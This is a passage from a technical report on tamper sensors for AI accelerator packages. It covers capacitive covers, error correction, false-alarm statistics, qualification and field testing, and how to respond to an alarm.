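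Immler and colleagues do not give values for the limits on total change and rate of change, which they say depend on the application. The rate limit can be estimated from the published noise. Each reading has noise of 130 points, so the difference between two successive readings has a standard deviation of 184 points. The circuit makes about 3,300 such comparisons a second, so a fleet of 100,000 covers would need a limit of 8.3 standard deviations, or roughly 1,500 points, to have one false alarm a year. Heat hardly affects this limit, because even if a value shifts by 700 points over a 40 °C rise, a cover that warms by 1 °C per second moves it by less than one point between scans.

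The limit on total change has to allow for the whole shift that heat causes between a cold start and full load, so it can miss an intrusion that causes a smaller change than that. If the change is also slow enough, the intrusion would pass both checks.

Comparing each capacitance with the average handles heat much better, because warming raises all 256 together. The 15% margin is nearly 7 picofarads, more than 200 times the measurement noise of 0.03 picofarads. Intact crossings already differ from the average by perhaps 10%, which uses up much of the margin, but noise alone would still practically never cause an alarm. A tiny crack could cause one, however, and the team attributed a few unusual capacitances to such cracks where the cover's flaps had been bent too tightly.

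The full capacitances might also help with the thermometer problem. They rise so regularly with temperature that Immler and colleagues suggest using them as a coarse temperature sensor. This sensor would be in exactly the same place as the electrodes and have almost no lag. A small hole would barely change the average of 256 crossings, so an attacker could not easily distort the correction by making one.

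### When error correction hides an attack

At power-up, the cover has to reproduce a key from its 128 capacitance differences. The designers start with intervals that extend 3.29 standard deviations of noise to either side of the enrolled value. Noise then puts a value in the wrong interval 0.1% of the time. Across 128 values, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 12%.

Without error correction, the device's own noise would make about one power-up in eight fail and register as tampering. A code that corrects up to four wrong values reduces this to about one in four million, provided the errors are independent.

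Wider intervals could also bring the failure rate below one in a million with no correction, but they would have to extend about 5.8 standard deviations each way. That would make them 75% wider, so each value would contribute about 0.8 bits less to the key, a loss of roughly 100 bits over the whole cover.

The drilling tests show how many wrong values the code can safely correct. Immler and colleagues calculate that a 0.3 mm hole changes at least 23 of the 128 values, and one such hole changed 47. After they drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the electrodes with fine copper wire, 18 values were still wrong. After a similar repair of a 0.3 mm hole, only eight were. The full-capacitance check would have detected both repairs, but the key alone would have detected the repair of the smaller hole only if the code corrected fewer than eight values.

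Heat reportedly causes fewer than three to five wrong values under normal conditions. That leaves a narrow gap between five and eight, which an attacker could widen by working at the enrollment temperature, because heat then uses none of the code's capacity.

The gap may not exist, because the figures for temperature drift conflict. Immler and colleagues found a drift of less than 130 points between −20 and 60 °C in a group of 16 values, and widened the intervals to about 500 points to absorb it. Garb and colleagues measured the whole cover and found larger shifts, up to 700 points for most values and 1,500 at worst. If these larger shifts are typical, a code strong enough to correct the 64 or so wrong values at 60 °C would also correct the values changed by any of the holes above. Intervals wide enough for a 700-point shift would be about 1,650 points across. Each value would then yield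 about 2.5 bits instead of 4.2, according to the formula the cover's designers use.

An ordinary code also ignores how far a value has moved. Immler and Uppund, in *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions*, measure this weakness by the largest change that can go undetected at one value, in multiples of the noise. With no correction, that is half an interval, or 250 points on the cover. A Reed–Solomon code, a common choice, counts only how many values are wrong, so a value that moves from one end of the scale to the other is one error, the same as a value that slips into the next interval. The largest undetected change at a single value is therefore the full 20,000 points.

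Converting the intervals to binary can worsen the problem by making a large shift look small. Engineers often number the intervals with a Gray code, in which neighbouring intervals differ by a single bit, so that a small shift causes a small error. But the first and last intervals also differ by a single bit (for example, 0000 and 1000 with 16 intervals), so the largest possible shift looks as harmless as the smallest.

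Immler and Uppund conclude that even advanced codes of these kinds are less sensitive to tampering than well-chosen intervals with no code. They propose a limited-magnitude code, which repairs a value only if it has moved to a nearby interval. A value that has moved farther stays wrong, and the key fails. This suits the different patterns that heat and drilling leave. The proposal also yields over 21% more usable key bits than earlier schemes with equal intervals. The code doesn't help with a 1,500-point heat shift unless the intervals are wider, because that shift moves a value three intervals away.

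Garb and colleagues note that a drill also disturbs whole groups of values at once, which a limit on each value's movement does not capture. Their wiretap code is based on a model in which a message reaches two receivers, one over a good line and the other over a noisier one. The good line represents the intact enclosure, with its ordinary noise and heat shifts, and the noisier line represents the drilled enclosure. They use simulations to find which parts of the encoded message survive on each line. They put the secret in the parts that can be recovered only when the enclosure is intact, random data in the parts that survive drilling, and fixed values in the parts that can be recovered in neither case.

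In their best design, 102 of the 128 encoded symbols are reliable in an intact enclosure. Drilling leaves 22 of these readable, so those 22 carry only random data. The 102 symbols make a 306-bit secret, and an attacker must still guess 100 bits after drilling. Making the key more reliable reduces security. At an error rate of 5% per symbol, the attacker would have to guess 163 bits, but the key would fail constantly. Reducing the error rate to one in a million leaves 100 bits to guess.

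The simulated key failed between one and four times per million attempts at 20 °C, depending on the decoder. For a device that powers up once a month, that is about 1.4 to 5.5 FIT, well below 14. With daily power-ups, it would be 42 to 167 FIT. Since noise causes these failures, a second attempt before the device erases anything would probably remove nearly all of them. Temperature is a larger obstacle, because the design covers 5 to 35 °C and a water-cooled H100 typically runs at 53 °C. The code would need new simulations, and probably wider intervals, before it could work next to an accelerator.

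### What zero false alarms costs in missed attacks

*Anti-Tamper Radio* shows the trade-off under changing conditions in a ten-day test on a working Dell server. Two antennas inside the server were used to record how radio waves travelled between them. The processors alternated between idle and full load about every three hours, so temperatures and fan speeds kept changing, while a robot repeatedly pushed a 1 mm thick needle 40 mm deep through 117 holes in the lid.

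The rhythm of the processor load was plainly visible in the readings. To reduce this effect, the team first recorded 300 responses under random load with no needle, then ignored the 30% of radio frequencies that varied most. This selection used no tampering data, so a manufacturer could do the same for every unit without attacking it.

They then set the threshold just high enough that no untampered reading crossed it. With a laboratory network analyser, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 positions, or 97 to 99%. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions, or 77 to 92%. The chips produced noisier readings, so avoiding false alarms required a higher threshold, which missed the needle at more positions. Each decision was based on the average of ten responses, which took 2.5 seconds with the analyser and 7 seconds with the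 chips.

Zero false alarms is weak evidence here because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the data, which ruled out false alarms in those ten days. The test also covered only 240 device-hours (one server for ten days), while 14 FIT means one false alarm in about 71 million device-hours.

The percentage of missed positions understates the problem. Some positions were easier to detect than others throughout the test, so an attacker with a similar server could find the weak spots in advance, and the chance of detection there might be close to zero. The tests also left out a region that the antennas covered poorly. A higher threshold enlarges such regions, so the designer has to know where they are as well as what share of positions the system misses.

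Ignoring unstable readings works better for radio than it would for a capacitive cover. Every radio frequency passes through much of the enclosure, so readings at the remaining 70% of frequencies can still respond to a needle almost anywhere. In a capacitive cover, each capacitance belongs to a particular pair or group of electrodes. Garb and colleagues therefore reject key schemes that use only the most reliable values, because they would leave blind spots in the cover.

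### Voting between sensors

A package could carry three sensors and raise an alarm only when two agree. Suppose each has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two do so on the same day is

3 × (10⁻⁴)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or 3 in 100 million. A single sensor would produce about 4,200 FIT of false alarms. Two-out-of-three voting would reduce that to 1.25 FIT.

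Sensors in one package share its heat, its power supply and often its measuring circuit. Reliability engineers describe this with a common-cause share, the fraction of each sensor's false alarms that come from events affecting all of them. If the share is 5%, the chance becomes

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + 3 × (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 5 in a million. That is nearly 170 times the independent figure and comes to about 210 FIT. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so making each sensor quieter by reducing its independent noise would barely help. To get down to 14 FIT, the common-cause share would have to be about 0.3%. The 5% is only an illustration, and no measured share for tamper sensors appears to be public.

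Three copies of one sensor would probably share far more than 5%, since the same warm-up shifts them all the same way. Different kinds of sensor should share less. A hot package changes a copper mesh's resistance by tens of percent, but the microcontroller's warming rate did not change with room temperature. Separate power supplies, converters and thermometers would reduce the share further. The four checks in Immler and colleagues' cover are not independent votes, because they use the same electrodes and much of the same circuit.

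Voting also makes attacks easier to miss, because a real intrusion must affect at least two of the sensors to raise an alarm. Opening the front of a package hardly changes the warming rate, and a hole through one mesh may leave the others intact. If each of the three sensors guards a different area, an attacker who trips only one goes undetected. The areas therefore have to overlap, which takes up more of the package's limited space. One compromise is to let a severe reading from any one sensor raise an alarm and to require agreement only for small deviations.

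If fatigue cuts a wire in one mesh and its vote stays at "tampered", a false reading from either of the other two completes the majority. This raises the chance of a false alarm to 2 in 10,000 a day, twice the chance with only one sensor. The system has to detect the permanent vote and remove it, or switch to a rule in which both remaining sensors must agree, until a technician can inspect the package.

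Voting among the sensors in a package cannot prevent a mass lockout if the same event affects every package in the hall. A system could also compare each package with its neighbours, much as the cover compares each crossing with the average. If a thousand packages deviate within the same second, a cooling or power fault is more likely than a thousand break-ins. But each package would then have to rely on messages from outside its enclosure, which an attacker who controls the network could fake. It might be safer to use the comparison only to delay a permanent response, while still stopping the chip.

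### Following drift without accepting an attack

A fixed threshold doesn't work for a sensor whose normal reading keeps changing. If the system can measure the drift separately, it can correct for it, as Anik and colleagues do with a second, rarely used sensor. Otherwise, it can update the reference. *Anti-Tamper Radio* suggests gradually renewing the reference to handle aging, but warns that the attacks this makes possible would need to be studied first.

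A simple method is to move the reference a small fraction of the way towards the current reading each day. In the earlier example, the sensor drifts by 3% over five years and the threshold is 1%. If the reference closes 1% of the gap each day, it trails the drift by about 0.16%, which leaves most of the threshold for noise and heat.

An attacker can also exploit these reference updates. An attacker who can change the reading by just under 0.01% a day stays within the threshold indefinitely and moves the reference by about 3.6% a year, six times faster than natural drift. Slower updates limit how far the attacker can move the reference, but they also make it lag further behind natural drift. If the reference closes only 0.2% of the gap each day, the attacker can move it by about 0.7% a year, but natural drift alone then keeps the reading 0.8% away from the reference, close to the 1% threshold.

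Many physical attacks can't happen slowly enough for gradual updating to hide them. A wire is either cut or intact, and a 0.3 mm hole changes at least 23 values of the capacitive cover within seconds. Gradual updating is riskier for sensors that detect changes an attacker can make in small steps, such as lifting a lid, thinning a layer or changing the cooling. An attacker with months of access could also deliberately age the package by heating it.

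Keeping two references limits the damage. A recent reference with a tight threshold would catch sudden changes. The original reference from enrollment would never be updated and would have a looser threshold, which caps the total change the system accepts over its life. In the example, this outer limit might be 4%, enough for the expected 3% drift and some noise. A slow attacker could still use any part of the 4% not taken up by natural drift, so the manufacturer needs good aging data to set the limit.

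The capacitive cover already works roughly like this. While running, it checks against the values from its latest power-up, but the key has to match the original enrollment. Drift between power-ups is harmless as long as the code can still recover the key. But an accelerator may run for months without a restart, so its power-up reference would become outdated.

The system must stop updating the reference when the package loses power. Someone could unplug a package and work on it for a week, so the first reading afterwards has to match the last trusted reference, with no allowance for gradual change. However, an intact package is also likely to be at its coldest and dampest then. The system could let the package warm up in a restricted state before judging the reading, but this would slow startup.

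A complete re-enrollment can absorb more drift than gradual updating, and Immler and colleagues mention it as an option for aged covers. Aged covers may rarely need it. After repeated exposure to 90 °C at 85% humidity and drying at 110 °C, most values returned to within 30 points of enrollment. The exceptions were in flaps that the team had not fixed in place. Because the covers had dried out first, the result is weak evidence about readings taken while they are damp. If re-enrollment is rare, requiring an inspection and an outside signature each time would add little work and would prevent the owner from approving a breached enclosure.

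## Testing that the sensor stays quiet

Once a manufacturer has chosen a sensor and a decision rule, it must measure how often they raise false alarms in practice, which the standard tests don't do. Reliability qualification, the set of stress tests a chip must pass before it goes on sale, checks that nothing fails under heat, moisture and repeated temperature changes. Security certification checks that a module responds safely when conditions leave its permitted range, and erasing the keys counts as a safe response. A sensor could pass both and still lock accelerators in a large fleet every day because of false alarms.

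### What the standard tests check

JEDEC, an industry standards body, sets out baseline acceptance tests for chips in *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022), the current edition of the main qualification standard. JEDEC does not intend the tests for extreme conditions such as car engine compartments, and it covers the reliability of parts mounted on a circuit board in a separate document. The baseline tests therefore leave out the board and the cooler, although both affect how an accelerator package bends in service.

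The longest heat test is the high-temperature operating life test. In the version that NASA (2023) summarizes, the manufacturer runs 77 parts from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours, and none may fail. The usual temperature is 125 °C. According to the standard, passing does not necessarily show that a part will last as long as a particular use requires.

For humidity, JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* keeps parts under voltage at 130 °C and 85% relative humidity for 96 hours. For a part that saturates with moisture within a day, the test is equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C and the same humidity. A large accelerator package probably takes longer, even at 130 °C, because the dies and lid block most of its surface and water must travel in from the edges. Its centre could still be fairly dry when the test ends.

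Temperature cycling moves unpowered parts between two extremes, often −40 and 125 °C, hundreds of times or more. JEDEC's warpage method measures how far an unmounted package bends over the range of soldering temperatures. This helps predict whether the solder balls will join the board properly, but it is little help in predicting what a sensor will read on a mounted package.

Engineers usually check the parts' electrical function before and after each stress test, and sometimes at a few points in between. So they would probably miss a sensor reading that crossed its threshold at hour 300 and recovered by hour 1,000.

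Security laboratories instead check whether a module stays secure outside its normal operating range. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) is the latest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3, which dates from 2019 and builds on the 2012 edition. It defines environmental failure protection as features that prevent conditions outside that range from compromising the module's security. The alternative is environmental failure testing, in which a laboratory shows that the module stays secure in such conditions. According to the testing company atsec (2024), FIPS 140-3 requires one or the other at security Level 3. At Level 4, the highest, it requires both the protection features and defences against deliberately induced faults.

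An early draft of FIPS 140-3 by NIST (2009), the US standards agency, describes protection circuits that continuously measure temperature and voltage, and either shut the module down or erase its keys when one of them leaves the normal range. It also describes a test in which the laboratory heats the module towards 200 °C and cools it towards −100 °C, stopping as soon as it shuts down, erases its keys or fails. The draft required this only at Level 4, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft's rules, a module that permanently destroys its keys one degree outside its normal range does as well as one that switches off and recovers. The test also doesn't count alarms inside that range over months of ordinary use.

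Laboratories take their methods from a companion document, ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), and from NIST's guidance, which is still changing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists a new item, "Environmental Testing", dated 20 November 2026. From January 2027, NIST will require vendors to evaluate the physical noise sources they use to generate random numbers under several operating conditions. A similar rule for tamper sensors would at least make vendors publish how far heat shifts a sensor's reading on an intact package.

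### Temperature limits borrowed from security modules

Many security modules have fixed temperature limits, which the designer of an accelerator's enclosure might be tempted to copy. The HP Atalla module mentioned earlier signals tampering below −20 °C or above 100 °C. Utimaco has owned the Atalla business since 2018, and its *Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025) gives the same limits for the current module, along with a second, narrower pair. Thales' *Security in Operation* gives limits for a competing product, the Luna USB HSM 7.

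| Module | Lower limit | Upper limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atalla, inner limits | 5 °C | 63 °C | Shuts down until the temperature returns to range |
| Atalla, outer limits | −20 °C | 100 °C | Erases its keys and never works again |
| Luna USB HSM 7 | 0 °C | 70 °C | Declares a "soft tamper" and shuts down while out of range |

The Atalla's inner limits apparently apply while the module has external power, and the outer ones while it runs on its battery. A working module that overheats therefore shuts down at 63 °C, 37 degrees below the temperature at which it erases its keys. This margin matters because the erasure takes less than half a millisecond and leaves the module permanently unusable. Thales, by contrast, treats overheating of its Luna PCIe card as a tamper event, which locks the module.

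These limits would not suit an accelerator. Hewlett-Packard's *Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem (ACS) Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2015) gives the power draw of an earlier Atalla as 9.4 watts, while an H100 draws up to 700 watts. A water-cooled H100 typically runs at 53 °C, only ten degrees below the Atalla's shutdown limit. Logic is permitted to reach 125 °C, so a die could be within its specification and still be 25 degrees hotter than the point at which an Atalla erases its keys.

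An accelerator also heats up much faster. At the rate estimated earlier for a loss of coolant, it would go from 53 to 63 °C in two seconds and reach 100 °C about seven seconds later. A shutdown at 63 °C protects the keys only if it cuts the accelerator's power within those seven seconds. If it stops only the security processor, the accelerator keeps heating the enclosure.

At the cold end, a package might get down to about −20 °C in transit, so a winter delivery could destroy it. The standard qualification tests would also set off the alarm. The life test runs at 125 °C and the humidity test at 130 °C, temperature cycling often goes down to −40 °C, and soldering takes the package to about 250 °C.

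Removing the temperature limits would be unsafe. Utimaco's enclosure has passed hardness tests at −20 and 100 °C, which are also its outer limits, so its resistance to attack beyond them is unproven. Attackers can also use extreme cold, because chilled memory keeps its contents for longer after the power goes off. For an accelerator, the shutdown limit should be above the highest temperature that the mission profile allows at the sensor's position. The erasure limit should be where the protection stops working, far enough beyond the shutdown limit for a shutdown to take effect first.

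### The test sequence

To measure false alarms, the manufacturer can put test packages through the same stages as the packages it will sell, with the sensor logging for as much time as possible.

**Assembly.** Workers solder the package to its board and fit the cooler while the response is disabled. They measure the sensor before and after soldering, because a trace that cracks at 250 °C would otherwise look like a field failure later. Disabling the response must not change the sensor. NIST has a similar rule for certification, under which a laboratory may use special equipment to provoke an error but may not alter the code or circuitry that produces the response. Arming the response should be irreversible, since an attacker could use a reversible switch to disarm it. The Atalla module generates its first keys when it enters its secure state in the factory, and it monitors continuously from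 then on.

**Stabilization and enrollment.** The manufacturer ages, cycles and rests the package, records the reference, and then arms the sensor. Measuring each part at three or four temperatures at this stage would show how much the parts differ in their response to heat. If they differ a lot, a single temperature correction for the whole product line will cause false alarms in the parts whose response is furthest from typical.

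**Stress testing with the sensor live.** The package now goes through heat, cycling and humidity while the sensor takes readings at its normal rate and logs each decision without acting on it. The log should include readings, temperatures and workload as well as alarms, so that engineers can later try other thresholds on the same data.

Load swings need their own test because a climate chamber warms the whole package evenly, while a training job heats the die within milliseconds and the substrate much later. The packages therefore have to run on real boards with real coolers, with power swinging between about 100 and 700 W every few seconds. At one swing every five seconds, a 1,000-hour test gives 720,000 swings. The test should also include sudden stops of about ten minutes, like those after a job crashes, and a few coolant interruptions. At least one run should use a full rack with all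 packages swinging in step, because this disturbs the power supply and coolant in ways that a single package on a bench does not.

The 96-hour humidity test is a poor imitation of damp service conditions. It may push adhesives past their glass transition and cause damage that would never happen in a data center. A slower test at 85 °C and 85% humidity avoids some of that risk. The 96-hour test also doesn't show how the reading changes as a damp package dries. To measure that, the engineers could store packages cold and damp, start them as a technician would after a delivery, and log every reading until the package has dried out.

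Ordinary qualification uses a separate group of parts for each stress. This is an efficient way to find weak materials, but some false alarms happen only after a combination of stresses. For example, cycling may open a small gap under an electrode, which has no effect until moisture gets in. At least some packages should go through every stress in turn and finish with a cold start.

At roughly $70,000 each, 231 complete packages would cost $16 million. The manufacturer could use cheaper packages with heaters in place of working dies, but these may not bend the same way. For example, the package that Yip and colleagues built with some blank silicon bent more than the one with all its memory stacks. IEC (2021), a guideline from the International Electrotechnical Commission, allows manufacturers to adjust sample sizes to save money. Testing a few real packages alongside many substitutes would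 be a reasonable compromise, if the engineers first check that both kinds give similar readings.

### How much service a stress test represents

Heat speeds up many chemical changes, so a short hot test can stand for years of cooler use. The usual estimate is the Arrhenius formula,

acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)],

where T₁ is the service temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the process depends on temperature. Engineers often assume 0.7 eV when they have no measurement. For a test at 125 °C and service at 55 °C, this gives

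exp[(0.7 ÷ 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1 ÷ 328 − 1 ÷ 398)] ≈ 78.

A 1,000-hour test is then equivalent to about 78,000 hours in service, or nearly nine years. The table shows how much this equivalent time varies with service temperature and activation energy.

| Service temperature | 0.3 eV | 0.7 eV | 1.0 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 6,500 hours | 78,000 hours | 500,000 hours |
| 85 °C | 2,700 hours | 9,800 hours | 26,000 hours |
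| 105 °C | 1,600 hours | 2,900 hours | 4,700 hours |

If the sensor is next to a die at 105 °C, the same test represents only four months, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. At 55 °C, it could represent between nine months and 57 years, depending on the activation energy. No activation energy for the drift of a tamper sensor on an accelerator appears to be public. The manufacturer can estimate one by aging groups of parts at two or three temperatures and comparing how fast their readings drift.

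The memory may not tolerate 125 °C. If its limit of 85 °C applies to the whole package, 1,000 hours of testing at that temperature simulates only about 8,000 hours, or 11 months, at 55 °C. Simulating five years of service would take seven and a half months.

Fatigue depends on the size and number of temperature swings. The Coffin–Manson relation estimates how many service cycles do as much damage as the test:

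service cycles = test cycles × (test swing ÷ service swing)ⁿ.

The exponent n depends on the material. It is often near 2 for soft metals such as solder and near 4 for harder metals, and can be higher still for brittle materials. A test of 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125 °C has a swing of 165 degrees. If a package in service goes through ten swings of 40 degrees a day, the test is equivalent to about 17,000 service cycles, or 4.7 years, with an exponent of 2, and about 290,000 cycles, or 79 years, with an exponent of 4.

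Whether the test is long enough depends on the exponent. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation remains useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If a successor arrives every two years, the first packages of a generation have to last 4.7 to 5.9 years. With an exponent of 4, the test covers many times that period, but with an exponent of 2 it barely covers 4.7 years. A mesh on a package contains copper, solder and polymer, which can have different exponents, so the safest choice is the lowest exponent among the materials whose failure could cause an alarm.

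The small swings during training could matter even more. Suppose the temperature near the die changes by 5 degrees, 9,000 times a day. With an exponent of 2, those swings would do as much damage as the whole 1,000-cycle test in about four months, but with an exponent of 4 they would take 360 years. The four-month figure is probably too pessimistic, because metal that stretches only slightly springs back with little lasting damage. A test with only large, slow cycles cannot show whether this is true of a particular sensor, which is another reason to include rapid load swings.

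Neither formula applies to false alarms caused by noise, a lagging thermometer or a sudden dip in voltage. Testing at 125 °C does not make these events more frequent by any known factor, so the manufacturer has to count them at realistic temperatures and loads to find out how often they happen.

### What zero alarms can prove

Suppose 231 parts run for 1,000 hours with the sensor live and none of them raises an alarm. If alarms happen at a constant rate λ and independently of each other, the chance of seeing none in T device-hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of no alarms is therefore

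λ = −ln 0.05 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ 231,000 per hour,

or about 13,000 FIT. This is the upper limit with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100,000 packages at that rate would have more than 11,000 false alarms a year, or about 31 a day. The sensor may be far better than that, but the test can't show it. To get the upper limit down to 14 FIT, the handling limit for the example fleet, the same 231 parts would have to run for 106 years without an alarm.

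If heat speeds up the cause of the alarms by a factor of 78, the 1,000 hours count as 78,000 and the limit falls to about 170 FIT. That is still 12 times too high, and the figure applies only to slow processes with the assumed activation energy.

The number of parts tested also limits what a test can show about the end of life. In NASA's example, testing 45 parts with no failures shows with 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of parts are defective. With 231 parts and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.3%. But at a rate of 14 FIT, only 0.06% of packages raise a false alarm over five years. Showing this with aged parts would take about 4,900 of them and cost around $340 million.

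But counting only alarms throws away most of the data. With one reading a second, 231 sensors produce more than 800 million readings in 1,000 hours. If none gets more than halfway to the threshold, the sensor is probably much quieter than 13,000 FIT. Engineers can test this by counting how many readings exceed 30%, 40% and 50% of the threshold and seeing how quickly the counts fall. This is still an extrapolation, and it misses rare events that produce a sudden jump, such as a crack or a burst of electrical noise. It is most useful for finding bad designs before the manufacturer pays for a large trial.

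### Breaking into aged packages

Because a disconnected sensor also raises no false alarms, the manufacturer has to show that a quiet sensor still detects intrusion, including after years of wear. Aging can make a sensor less sensitive as well as noisier, as it did in the simulations by Anik and colleagues.

The trials should use new and aged packages from the same lots, and record how far each intrusion moves the reading. If a hole shifts a new sensor's reading by 20 standard deviations and an aged sensor's by eight, both may raise the alarm even though the margin has shrunk by more than half, which a record of detections alone would not show.

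Garb and colleagues consider one attacker who removes the enclosure while the device is off and another who drills a small hole while it is running. An accelerator needs trials of both attacks at several temperatures. Attacks may be hardest to detect on a hot package if the rule allows larger deviations at high temperatures. The trials should also include finer tools than the 300-micrometre drill that the enclosure's designers planned for, since lasers can make holes just tens of micrometres wide.

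The position of each hole also matters, because an attacker would look for weak spots like those in the server lid in *Anti-Tamper Radio*. Engineers should map the weak spots on a few new packages, then repeat the attacks at those spots on aged ones. Averaging results over random positions would overstate how well the sensor detects such attacks.

These trials destroy expensive parts. If all of 59 attacks at a weak spot raise the alarm, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the sensor detects at least 95% of such attacks. Showing that it detects at least 99%, with the same confidence, takes 299 attacks without a miss. With a new package for each attack, that would cost about $4 million or $21 million. The manufacturer could save money by using packages that operators retired because a compute die or memory stack failed, as long as the sensor still works. These packages have also aged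 under real conditions, although one that failed early may not be typical of the fleet.

For the rest of the fleet, a built-in test can imitate part of an intrusion without damage. Once a day, a switch could connect a tiny capacitor to an electrode or add a little resistance to a mesh, and the system would check that the reading changed by the expected amount. The test confirms that the measuring circuit still responds, but not that the mesh still covers a corner where the film has lifted.

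### A year in shadow mode

Only a large fleet provides enough device-hours to confirm a false-alarm rate near 10 FIT. In shadow mode, the sensors run on working accelerators and log their decisions, but alarms do not trigger a response. One year on 100,000 packages gives 876 million device-hours. If no alarms occur in that time, the upper limit on the rate is about 3.4 FIT with 95% confidence. Three months without an alarm on the same fleet would be enough to confirm a rate below 14 FIT.

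The trial can still confirm a rate below 14 FIT if the fleet has up to six alarms in the year. But a sensor has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. At a true rate of 7 FIT, the fleet would average about six alarms a year, and would fail the trial four times out of ten by having seven or more.

Someone has to check whether each alarm was false. If an inspector opens every package that raises an alarm, 14 FIT works out to about 12 inspections a year for the whole fleet. Without inspections, real tampering could be counted as false alarms, which could lead the manufacturer to loosen a threshold that was working correctly.

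The trial provides much less evidence about mass lockouts, because the calculation treats the 100,000 packages as independent, while a cooling failure or a faulty update affects thousands together. For such events, one fleet observed for a year is a single observation. If none occurs, the upper limit is still three a year. Showing that they happen less than once a century would require watching 300 fleets for a year each. Deliberate tests are more informative. An operator can raise the coolant temperature across a hall, stop and restart all the jobs at once, or install an update on one row first, and see how many sensors approach their thresholds together.

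Shadow mode also leaves the accelerators less protected, because an intrusion during that year produces only a log entry. If the log reaches an inspector and the owner cannot edit it, the sensor still provides evidence of tampering, but it cannot stop an attacker from using the chip. Petrie and Aarne want their system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for major data-center construction. A full year's trial would be hard to complete before then, so the first accelerators might have to ship with their sensors in shadow mode, and an authorized update would arm the response later.

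Even a first year without false alarms is little evidence about wear-out. The limit of 3.4 FIT holds only if the rate stays constant, but fatigue cracks and lifted layers become more common with age. Engineers often model this with a Weibull distribution, in which the fraction of parts that have failed by time t grows roughly as t to the power β while the fraction is small. A constant rate corresponds to β = 1.

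Suppose β is 4, an illustrative value for fatigue, and the expected number of false alarms from cracked meshes is one in the fleet's first year. The fleet then has a 37% chance of no such alarms that year. By the end of the fifth year, the expected total is 5⁴, or 625. About 370 of those alarms come in the fifth year, a rate of around 420 FIT. That is more than 100 times the limit that a first year without alarms would seem to establish.

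Adding more new packages to the trial doesn't solve this, because even a million one-year-old packages provide no evidence about the fifth year. The fleet needs some packages that are older than the rest. Say an operator in the same example started 2,000 packages two years before the main fleet and ran them under similar loads. By the end of the main fleet's second year, it would have had about 16 false alarms. The older packages, at the end of their fourth year, would have had about five, which is 16 times as many per package as in the main fleet. The manufacturer would then have time to change the decision rule or plan replacements before most of the fleet reached that age.

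## Responding to an alarm and restoring a wrongly locked accelerator

Even sensors that meet a limit of 14 FIT raise about 12 false alarms a year in a fleet of 100,000 packages. The harm depends on the response. A log entry takes some of an inspector's time, while a blown fuse destroys a working accelerator.

### What a false alarm destroys

The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most severe.

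| Response | What a false alarm destroys | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Nothing | Someone reviews the log |
| Missed health report | Nothing | Someone finds out why the reports stopped |
| Withdrawn attestation | Proof of how the owner uses the package in the meantime | An outside party accepts the package again |
| Reduced function | Some of the package's computing time | An outside party lifts the restriction |
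| Erased keys | The keys, and any data they protect that has no other copy | An outside party installs new keys |
| Permanent disablement | The package | The operator buys a new one |

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" health report and that someone investigate when a report doesn't arrive. An attacker can't hide an intrusion by cutting the cable, because a missing report also raises the alarm. But network faults also stop reports. If each package reports once an hour and one report in a million is lost, the example fleet has 876 needless investigations a year. Waiting for two missing reports in a row would remove nearly all of these if losses were independent, but a broken network switch can cut off a whole rack for hours.

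Attestation is a signed statement by a chip that it is genuine and its protection is intact. A package that can no longer attest keeps computing, but outsiders have no reason to trust what it reports. Reducing the package's function is a stricter response. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processors exchange encryption keys before their accelerators can work together. They could withhold those keys from a package with an unresolved alarm. The package could then run diagnostic tests but not join a large training job.

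Some chips already on sale let the customer decide much of the response to an alarm. When a voltage, frequency or temperature monitor trips in a PolarFire FPGA, the chip only notifies the customer's logic, according to Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*. That logic can ignore the event, disable the input and output pins, lock down the chip, reset it or erase it. A lockdown activates all the chip's access locks and cancels any earlier unlocking, according to Microchip's *Tamper Detection and Tamper Responses*.

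Microchip's *Zeroization* describes two kinds of erasure for PolarFire chips. "Like New" destroys the customer's data and keys, but the customer can program the chip again. "Non Recoverable" also destroys the factory keys, and the chip never works again. The non-recoverable mode is the default for designs that leave out Microchip's tamper block. After either erasure, the chip issues a certificate with its serial number and a digest of the erased memory. A regulator that keeps count of accelerators could accept a similar certificate as proof that a locked package is out of use.

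Intel leaves the tamper response of its Stratix 10 FPGAs off by default (Intel, 2023). Customers can enable "self-kill" separately for each detection method, but only after loading a signed certificate that permits it. Intel's *Agilex 7 Device Security Manual* explains that self-kill on a later family wipes the chip and then blows fuses so that it can't be configured again. An accelerator maker could also set the response separately for each detection method, so that a cut mesh destroys the package while a high temperature only locks it.

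### Acting quickly and acting permanently

The main argument for immediate, irreversible action is that the owner may be the intruder. An owner who opens an accelerator can work on it for months, and can cut the power before a slow response finishes. If the authority can reverse a lockout, the intruder can also attack the restoration process by stealing a signing key or deceiving an inspector, whereas a destroyed chip can't be restored.

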